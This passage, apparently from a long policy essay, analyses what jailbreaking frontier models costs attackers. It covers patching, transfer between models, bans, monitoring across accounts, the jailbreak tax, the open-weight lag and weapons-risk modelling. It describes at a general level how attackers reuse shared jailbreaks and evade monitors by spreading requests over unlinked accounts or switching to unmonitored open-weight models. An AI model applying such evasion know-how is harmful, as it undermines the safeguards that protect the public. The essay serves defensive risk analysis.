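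A patch can stop later users altogether. Suppose each use has a 0.1% chance of alerting the company, which then blocks the jailbreak. The jailbreak lasts 1,000 uses on average, so *F* is $100 a use. If the chance is 5%, it lasts 20 uses on average and *F* is $5,000 a use. A widely shared jailbreak gets blocked sooner, so a criminal might keep it secret or sell it to a few people, while a hobbyist who wants attention might post it at once.

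### When does a jailbreak work on another model?

A shared jailbreak is more useful if it works on several models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He studied when this happens, using 20 open-weight models from three families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

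They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score, and counted the prompt as successful if its best score was at least 0.5. Then they checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, for all 380 pairs of models.

They also measured how alike the models were, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly in its internal activity, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. When two models were very alike, a jailbreak that was strong on one was reliably more likely to succeed on the other. Some less similar pairs also shared weaknesses, so a difference between two models doesn't guarantee protection.

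If two bookshops buy their chatbots from the same supplier, wording that gets one chatbot to reveal a book's ending will probably work on the other. A third shop with a very different chatbot may be safer, but that isn't guaranteed.

The study tested only the refusals that the models had learned in training. Angell and colleagues recommend adding external classifiers, which a developer can upgrade without changing the model. FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that well-defended products can resist jailbreaks that work on others. None of the 448 combinations that worked as universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 did so for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's test doesn't show how much of this was due to classifiers and how much to better refusal training.

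### How long does a jailbreak last?

A jailbreak written for one model can also work on a later one. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request the testers made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on 100% of the requests.

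This took about 15 minutes of effort. The testers also used two attacks of their own, which took about 45 and 150 minutes and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The quickest attack was the one that somebody else had already developed. Its time was close to the 10 minutes that the UK AI Security Institute's expert needed to find and apply a public jailbreak.

DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI, so the jailbreak was at most about five months old. The two models come from the same developer and may be very similar internally, which would fit the pattern Angell and colleagues found, but FAR.AI didn't measure their similarity.

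Struppek and colleagues tested the model through DeepSeek's online service, where the company could have blocked the jailbreak. The jailbreak will keep working on downloaded copies, which DeepSeek can't patch.

Developers of hosted models can respond much faster. In the hypothetical safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer patches every 24 hours. They argue that someone who finds a universal jailbreak might benefit from only a few answers before it stops working, because a person working on a long project spends most of the day on tasks other than questioning the model. Someone who needs fifty answers over three months would then need many jailbreaks, but one would be enough to get three answers.

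A red-teamer with a prepared list of requests could get through all of them in an afternoon, which would make daily patching look useless. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that in tests, the developer should patch every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. That number should be the most that a real attacker could use in a day.

They also suggest a way to test patching when jailbreaks are rare. The developer makes many edited versions of one jailbreak and gives each red team member a different one. This resembles how people share and adapt jailbreaks. If the patch stops only the original wording, most of the team will still get through.

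Real-world evidence on patching is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute partly attributes improvements in some companies' biology safeguards to the rapid repair of universal jailbreaks, but it didn't measure that effect separately. Anthropic's classifier still missed nearly all Boundary Point Jailbreaking attacks three months after the method became public, and the institute expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI blocked for GPT-5.6. A company can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about, so an attacker who uses one rarely may keep it for a long time.

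### Bans and identity checks

Patching a jailbreak stops it from working for everyone, whereas a ban affects only one account. How much bans raise *c* depends on the price of a new account. If each use carries a 20% chance of a ban and a replacement account costs $5, bans add an average of $1 to the cost of each use. If identity checks raise the price of a replacement to $500, bans add an average of $100. Banning people quickly therefore adds very little to *c* if they can sign up again with a new email address.

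Companies also have to avoid banning innocent people. Suppose a million people use a model in a day and ten of them are planning something terrible. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users will flag about 1,000 of them, along with at most ten guilty ones. The company can have staff review them all, but if it bans everyone the monitor flags, about 99% of the bans will be mistakes.

Sharing a jailbreak makes bans less effective, because bans usually depend on a user's record. If 100 people make three harmful requests each, no single account looks very suspicious, whereas one account that made all 300 would.

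It's hard to say how much bans add to *c*, because neither the UK institute's $330 price for its attack nor FAR.AI's prices include them. This is a large gap in the evidence, since bans and identity checks are among the few defences that raise costs for every user, including those who got their jailbreak for free.

### Monitoring across accounts

Batch-level monitoring can catch patterns that are not visible in any single account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets around the world, splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

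Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this during the attack. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they are part of the same harmful project. Most requests never reach this last step, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

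The researchers tested the new monitor on hacking exercises that an attacker had spread over many accounts. They hid these among 10 or 100 times as many innocent conversations. At a modest rate of false alarms, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. The new monitor caught the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor, often before the most harmful stages.

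For two months, red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor tried to beat it, and the researchers used the results to improve it. To their surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers kept reusing versions of the same jailbreak across accounts. This is encouraging for the problem of sharing, because the more people use one jailbreak, the more similar requests a monitor can group together, even if each person makes only a few.

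The monitor's advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew, though it didn't disappear. A popular model has far more than 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, so the advantage could be much smaller in practice. The study also used simulated traffic and covered only hacking.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that tracking all of a user's requests showed promise against covert misuse that many existing defences struggled to identify. This works best if the company knows which requests come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that monitoring needs support from other measures, such as reliable ways to link accounts or a cost for creating new identities.

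### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, a loss that Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named and measured. Everyone who uses the jailbreak suffers this loss, so it belongs in *c*. They define the tax as the share of the model's accuracy that is lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and dangerous to try. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. For one model, they reworded the problems to sound dangerous, for example by asking it to add up numbers of bombs. They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals did not affect the measure of answer quality.

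The jailbreak tax varied widely, even among jailbreaks that got past the refusals about equally often. A jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples hardly affected accuracy, while some that rewrite the request, including PAIR, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. A jailbreak with a near-perfect attack success rate can therefore still be almost useless.

How much the tax matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. Someone who can will ask again, needing on average 1 / (1 − tax) times as many attempts per correct answer, while someone who can't will build on the mistake. The last column below assumes this second attacker needs ten correct answers in a row and the model is normally right 95% of the time.

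| Jailbreak tax | Cost of a correct answer, if the user can check | Chance of ten correct answers, if the user can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 60% |
| 7.7% | 1.08 times normal | 27% |
| 33.1% | 1.5 times normal | 1% |
| 92% | 12.5 times normal | Practically zero |

A 7.7% tax is a small nuisance to an expert, but it cuts a novice's chance of success by more than half. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes aren't independent and a novice would notice some of them.

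The 7.7% and 33.1% come from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Anthropic's researchers ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The researchers gave only Opus 4.6 extra time to think, so its greater ability may not explain the whole difference.

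The jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. The average loss across models was 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts and 21.8% on GPQA. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. If that result holds up, this loss of performance could still be a real obstacle to long projects.

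Longer jailbreaks also tended to have a higher tax. The rank correlation between the number of tokens a jailbreak added and the drop in accuracy it caused was 0.69, where 1 would mean that a longer jailbreak always reduced accuracy more. So although length is a poor guide to how hard a jailbreak was to find, it may indicate how useful the jailbreak is.

However, an attacker can choose the jailbreak with the lowest tax. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking when it had extra time to think. Versions of the attack that were better at fooling the classifier did no more damage to the answers, so a stricter classifier wouldn't necessarily raise the tax. The researchers advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

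The study has limits that could affect this advice. It covers one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average tax doesn't measure the tax on the ones that work.

### Switching to another model

These are the costs of attacking one particular model, and an attacker can usually switch to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone who gets a refusal will probably try several models until they give up, get noticed or find one that is easy to break. This is the weakest-link problem again. FAR.AI's prices range from $58 to over $14,000, so an attacker might save thousands of dollars by switching.

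But the cheapest model is only useful if it can do the job. The relevant price is therefore the lowest among the models that are capable enough for the task. Suppose there are three models, with these invented scores and prices:

| Model | Capability score | Cost of getting harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| A, hosted, strong safeguards | 90 | $50,000 |
| B, hosted, weak safeguards | 80 | $300 |
| C, open-weight | 70 | $20 |

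A task that needs a score of 60 costs an attacker $20, because C can do it. One that needs 75 costs $300, and one that needs 85 costs $50,000. If A's developer improves its safeguards until they cost $500,000 to beat, attackers whose tasks need 80 or less still pay the same. And if somebody releases an open-weight model that scores 90, every task in the example costs about $20, even though A's safeguards haven't weakened.

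Open-weight models are usually the easiest option for attackers. Removing their trained refusals takes little work, and the UK AI Security Institute points out that whoever runs the model can also switch off any separate monitors. One person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy, so most users don't have to do that work themselves.

Attackers may not need to alter some open-weight models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let it help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models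 are also much cheaper to run than closed ones.

An attacker who switches to a weaker model loses some capability, and we can compare this loss with the jailbreak tax. Even with an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with extra thinking did better than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. On four of them, it came within a few percentage points of an unjailbroken Opus 4.5, which is about ten weeks older. So an average jailbreak set the attacker back by roughly one model release. Switching to the best open-weight model can set them back further, but it is much easier. Many attackers would probably accept an older model unless their task needs the newest one.

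### How much time do strong safeguards buy?

Even if open-weight models eventually catch up, the UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on closed models can delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders can use the ability for their own work, governments can strengthen the rules, and society can prepare. The institute doesn't expect to stop all misuse this way, partly because the falling cost of developing a model with any given ability makes it very difficult to ensure that every such model has good safeguards.

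The length of the buffer depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Several groups have estimated this lag by finding which closed model a new open-weight model matches and checking how old that closed model is. The UK institute AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer ones. The latest estimate, published in October 2026 and listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

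| Source of the estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, late 2025 | Overall and long tasks | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

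For CAISI, the lags are the time between GLM-5.2's release and that of the closed models it found similar.

Estimates of the lag don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2, while Epoch AI's estimate for overall ability rose slightly. The lag also depends on when it is measured. If a new open-weight model is four months behind at release and nobody releases a better one for three months, the lag can grow to seven months.

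A buffer of six or seven months is short. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. At that lag, open-weight models would have matched them in October or November 2026. Open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged to have reached its "Critical" threshold in September, in March or April 2027. These dates assume that the lag stays the same and that some company chooses to release the weights of a model that capable.

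None of the estimates is specific to biology, where safeguards are strongest. Open-weight models could be further behind or closer there than in cybersecurity, so we can't assume the same figure applies.

A closed model's safeguards also have to keep lasting jailbreaks out of circulation for the whole period of about half a year, though they don't have to be unbreakable forever. Experts jailbroke GPT-5.6 within hours, but the buffer remained because they reported the jailbreaks to OpenAI instead of passing them on to criminals. If an attacker had found and shared the same jailbreaks, the buffer would have ended for everyone who received one, at least until OpenAI patched them.

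For some abilities, the buffer has already ended. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Better safeguards on closed models can't take that ability away from people who already have GLM-5.3's weights, but browser makers can reduce the damage by getting fixes to users sooner.

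## How high would the cost have to be to prevent a catastrophe?

If open-weight models catch up with closed ones in about half a year, safeguards on a closed model only have to hold for that long. How much an attack should cost in the meantime depends on who might attempt one and how much harm they could do.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). For misuse, the most relevant part of the definition covers models that give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

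The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to recite a textbook therefore doesn't count, even if the textbook is dangerous. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift, since both depend on what the model adds.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same numbers, 50 deaths or $1 billion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no general number, but one of its thresholds concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A "catastrophe" can therefore mean anything from 50 deaths to millions, and a safeguard that is good enough against the smallest of these may be far too weak against the largest.

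### Why the few who get through matter most

A safeguard that stops 99% of scammers probably prevents most of the losses from scams, because one scammer does about as much damage as another and, as Florêncio and Herley argued, many will give up once they stop making a profit. With weapons, a single success could be catastrophic even if thousands of other attempts fail, so we need to know who is in the 1% that the safeguard doesn't stop.

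One way to do this is to divide attackers into kinds and add up the harm to expect from each:

expected harm = Σ *n* · *s* · *u* · *H*

Here *n* is the number of attackers of one kind, *s* is the share of them who can still afford a jailbreak, *u* is the uplift, or how much the model raises each attacker's chance of success, and *H* is the harm a success would cause. A higher attack cost directly changes only *s*.

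Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a catastrophe in a given year. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the last three columns show how many of these people we should expect to succeed because of the model.

| Budget | People | Uplift for each | Free jailbreak | $1,000 jailbreak | $10,000 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 900 | 0.01% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
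| Over $10,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

A $10,000 jailbreak cost stops 99% of the people but removes only 64% of the expected successes, because the ten people who can pay are also the most likely to succeed. If the odds are the same every year, the chance of at least one success in ten years is still 63% at that cost, compared with 94% if the jailbreak is free.

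The result depends heavily on the ten people in the third row. If a success by one of them would do ten times as much harm as a success by anyone else, the barrier removes only 15% of the expected harm. But if they already have most of the knowledge they need, so that the model adds only 0.1% to their chances, the barrier removes 95% of the expected successes. The table also assumes that nobody shares a jailbreak. If one of the ten posts theirs online, the other 990 can use it until the developer patches it.

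Nobody knows the real numbers, and *n* is especially hard to estimate, but it isn't zero. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### What a jailbreak adds to the budget

The novices that Clymer and colleagues consider have less than $30,000. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. The next table compares some of the earlier jailbreak prices with $30,000 and with an assumed $3 million for the team.

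| Price of a jailbreak | Share of $30,000 | Share of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| $330, fees for Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| $581, Gemini 3.1 Pro in cybersecurity | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the strongest models | 47% | 0.5% |

An increase from $330 to $14,200 would therefore be a serious problem for a novice but barely noticeable for the team. A jailbreak would have to cost $300,000, about 21 times FAR.AI's lower bound, to use up a tenth of the team's budget. Even that probably wouldn't stop a group that had already spent years on a weapon. Such groups are rare. The best-known is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made its own chemical weapons and used them to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995.

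The same is true of time. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it, which is 80 hours of full-time work. Seven hours of jailbreaking would add about 9% to the shortest such attempt. It would add less than 0.1% to an attempt by five people working full-time for a year, which is about 10,000 hours.

Money, time and skill are also hard to exchange for one another. A novice with $30,000 could in theory hire an expert, but the expert might report the plan to the police. A novice who works alone may fail to jailbreak a model at any price, because the published prices are for attackers who already have the tools and know how to use them. Even with a working jailbreak, the novice would still have to do the laboratory work.

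### How much do models help novices?

The most direct evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus but are safe to practise. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

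The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. So even when participants didn't have to get past any classifiers, almost all of them failed.

The models may still have helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the main measure. If AI had tripled the odds of completing the central tasks, they would have had a 73% chance of detecting the effect. If it had doubled the odds, they would have had only a 36%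 chance.

The participants' experience suggests why AI didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone than by reading instructions. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have been able to tell. People who used the models more didn't do noticeably better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

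AI seems to help much more with work on paper. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the success rate.

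*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test with long written answers about viruses, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same. That exception fits poorly with the institute's result, so the benefit may depend a lot on the exact task and how researchers mark it.

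All these results are for older models:

| Study | Models | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last weeks | 5.2% completed the central tasks, against 6.6% without |
| UK AI Security Institute, written instructions | From a report on models released up to October 2025 | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible set |
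| *LLM Novice Uplift*, computer tasks | Released by February 2026 | Over 17% accuracy, against about 5% |

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case, because models will improve and people will get better at using them. Their participants had only eight weeks, but the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, an advantage real attackers lack.

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. That could be true even though few participants in the trial succeeded. A model can give good guidance that most beginners can't carry out in eight weeks, and the few who can are the people who matter in the expected-harm formula.

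### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

Deciding how high an attack's cost needs to be requires connecting that cost to the chance of harm. Developers can try to do this with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, borrows the term from the UK Ministry of Defence, which uses it for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to help anyone cause a catastrophe. If it is, the developer has to argue that its safeguards make up for that capability.

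Clymer and colleagues' example is of this second type. Experts first write a set of requests like those a real attacker would make. Red-teamers try to get answers past the safeguards, while the developer records how long each answer takes, adds time for the account bans they would have suffered, and extends the results into a smooth curve. The developer then puts this curve into a model of the risk:

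*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In this formula, *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a success. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* will succeed, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* twice, once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that releasing the model adds.

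The red-teamers' results come in through *p*(*t*). If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) days in total, then

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker therefore makes the same progress as with an unguarded model, but *E*(*r*) days later. Some attackers will have given up by then.

Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year. Sixty give up after 4 weeks, thirty after 12 and ten after 40, so they put in 1,000 weeks of work in total. Each week raises a person's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points without AI and by 0.1 with an unguarded model. Everyone works 40 hours a week and needs answers to three requests a day, the most that Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical experts think a novice could use.

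| Situation | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.20 | – |
| Unguarded model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Each person loses 7 hours once | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Each person loses 80 hours once | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Each person loses 7 hours on every request | 0.28 | 0.08 |

In the UK institute's comparison, an expert took 7 hours to jailbreak the newer system. A one-time delay of that length removes only about 2% of the risk that the model adds. Even if novices take 80 hours, the one-time delay removes a quarter. Adding 7 hours to every request removes about 90%. In the cost formula, adding time to *c* therefore reduces risk far more here than adding the same time to *F*.

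The unguarded model makes people progress five times as fast, so to cancel its help completely, the safeguards would have to make everything take five times as long. With 15 requests a week, that is a delay of almost 11 hours per request. These numbers are invented, and real progress isn't steady, but the method gives a target for the attack cost. The target rises as models get better, because a model that makes people progress ten times as fast would need safeguards that slow them down tenfold.

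### The weakest assumption

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the assumptions behind their formulas are false, and they try to choose assumptions that overestimate the risk. For example, the developer measures how long skilled red-teamers take, although novices would usually take longer. They also warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies needlessly.

The most fragile assumption seems to be that the developer will have time to react when the safeguards fail. The developer in the example promises to fix the problem within a month or, if it can't, to restrict access to the model. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers need time to benefit from the model's help. A month would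 therefore have been enough, at least with their example numbers.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is a partial test of this assumption, since Anthropic's classifier still missed nearly all such attacks three months after the method became public. A developer whose only defence was a better classifier would have missed the one-month deadline and used up the whole three months. Anthropic has other defences, so the risk did not necessarily become unacceptable. But a month can be too short to repair a classifier, and restricting access to a popular model would be very expensive.

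If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret, the three months start when the attacker first uses it, and the developer may not start work on a fix until much later.

Clymer and colleagues say their approach works poorly when an attacker needs only a few requests or can cause damage quickly, and they leave such cases for future research. Cybersecurity may be one of them, because a person who jailbroke a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could do a lot of damage before the next repair, whether repairs were monthly or even daily.

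A safety case also assumes that the safeguards stay on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic itself disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Outside vendors had vetted the approximately 50,000 people with access, but according to Anthropic's report, many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

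Outside red-teamers were spending thousands of hours trying to get past Anthropic's classifiers, but an attacker who got a job with one of these vendors wouldn't have had to get past them. No estimate of the cost of a jailbreak would have included this route. In the example with 100 people, a single person with this kind of access could copy out the answers for the others.

### Have companies or governments named a cost?

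Companies and governments have written a lot about which capabilities are dangerous but much less about how hard a dangerous model should be to jailbreak. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists safety policies from twelve developers. All of them include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds and describe how they reduce the risk and use outside testers, but it doesn't specify what an attack should cost.

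OpenAI sorts models into tiers for each kind of risk. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of creating a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI says it won't release a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an earlier document, similarly requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Both standards leave room for judgement, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model that takes six hours to jailbreak meets them.

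Anthropic also has separate thresholds for models that could help people with basic training and models that could help well-resourced teams. For the first, it recommends that developers make a strong case that their protections are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For the second, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

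The words "reliably" and "sustainably" mean that Anthropic's recommendation covers how well a jailbreak works and how long it lasts, as well as the cost of finding it. An expert who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak that the developer blocks the next day hasn't got around the protections sustainably, but one who spends seventy hours finding a jailbreak that then works for a year has.

In the plan for its own models, Anthropic sets a more concrete standard, promising classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. But attackers' tools improve, so the cost of an attack could fall even if Anthropic keeps this promise.

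Timm and colleagues come closer to naming a cost with their price bands and a minimum standard. Under that standard, models should withstand most attacks that people can find by "low-cost automated means". They say a sufficient level is much harder to define than this minimum because attackers vary and look for the weakest link.

Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also takes effort into account. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. However, the scale rates how serious a jailbreak is once somebody has found it, and sets no threshold for how many months of work a jailbreak must take for a model to be safe to release.

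It may be better not to fix a price in law or policy, because attacks can get cheaper so quickly. A regulator could instead set an acceptable level of risk and require developers to show regularly that attacks on their models cost enough to meet it. Clymer and colleagues' method is designed for this, but it relies on numbers that experts have to guess.

### Novices or determined groups?

Experts could agree on all of these methods and still disagree about how useful a higher attack cost is, because they disagree about which attackers cause most of the risk.

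One view is that delaying novices provides most of the benefit. There are presumably far more novices than organised groups, and a model can teach them more because they know less. They are also the most likely to give up. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the most important threat was a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone could find online and use to get continuing guidance. It believed its safeguards greatly reduced this risk by making such jailbreaks much harder to produce. On this view, it isn't a serious failure if the UK institute's experts can still break a model, as long as their jailbreaks don't reach the public.

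The trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence both for and against this view. It suggests that laboratory work stops most novices even if they have a free jailbreak, so a novice who also faces safeguards has two hard problems to solve. But if laboratory work would have stopped the people the safeguards block, the safeguards prevent fewer catastrophes than the number of people blocked would suggest.

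The other view is that determined groups account for most of the risk, because they can do the laboratory work. Suppose a novice has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, and AI multiplies it by 1.4, the trial's estimate for a typical task. AI then adds 0.004 percentage points. If a skilled group has a 10% chance and AI multiplies it by only 1.1, AI adds 1 percentage point, or 250 times as much. Novices would have to outnumber skilled groups by 250 to 1 for AI to add as many expected successes among novices, and a skilled group's success would probably do more harm.

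These groups can easily pay any published jailbreak price, but they may need the model less because they can recruit scientists. This stops being reassuring once a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which means it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A group with money but no such specialist would gain enormously from that model and would pay far more than $14,200 for it.

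Which view is right probably depends on the model. The models in the trial helped beginners a little and often got difficult details wrong, so one can reasonably argue that deterring novices is most of what their safeguards can achieve. If a model can do a leading specialist's work, we should worry more about the few groups that could use it, and a costlier jailbreak would do little to stop them.

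Developers can still make an attack riskier for those groups. Suppose each harmful request has a 0.5% chance of starting an investigation that leads to the person behind it. Someone who makes 50 requests has a 22% chance of getting caught, while a group that makes 1,000 over a long project has a 99% chance. The group can't avoid this just by spending more on the jailbreak, but it can try to hide by spreading its requests over many accounts, or switch to an unmonitored open-weight model if one is good enough for the job.
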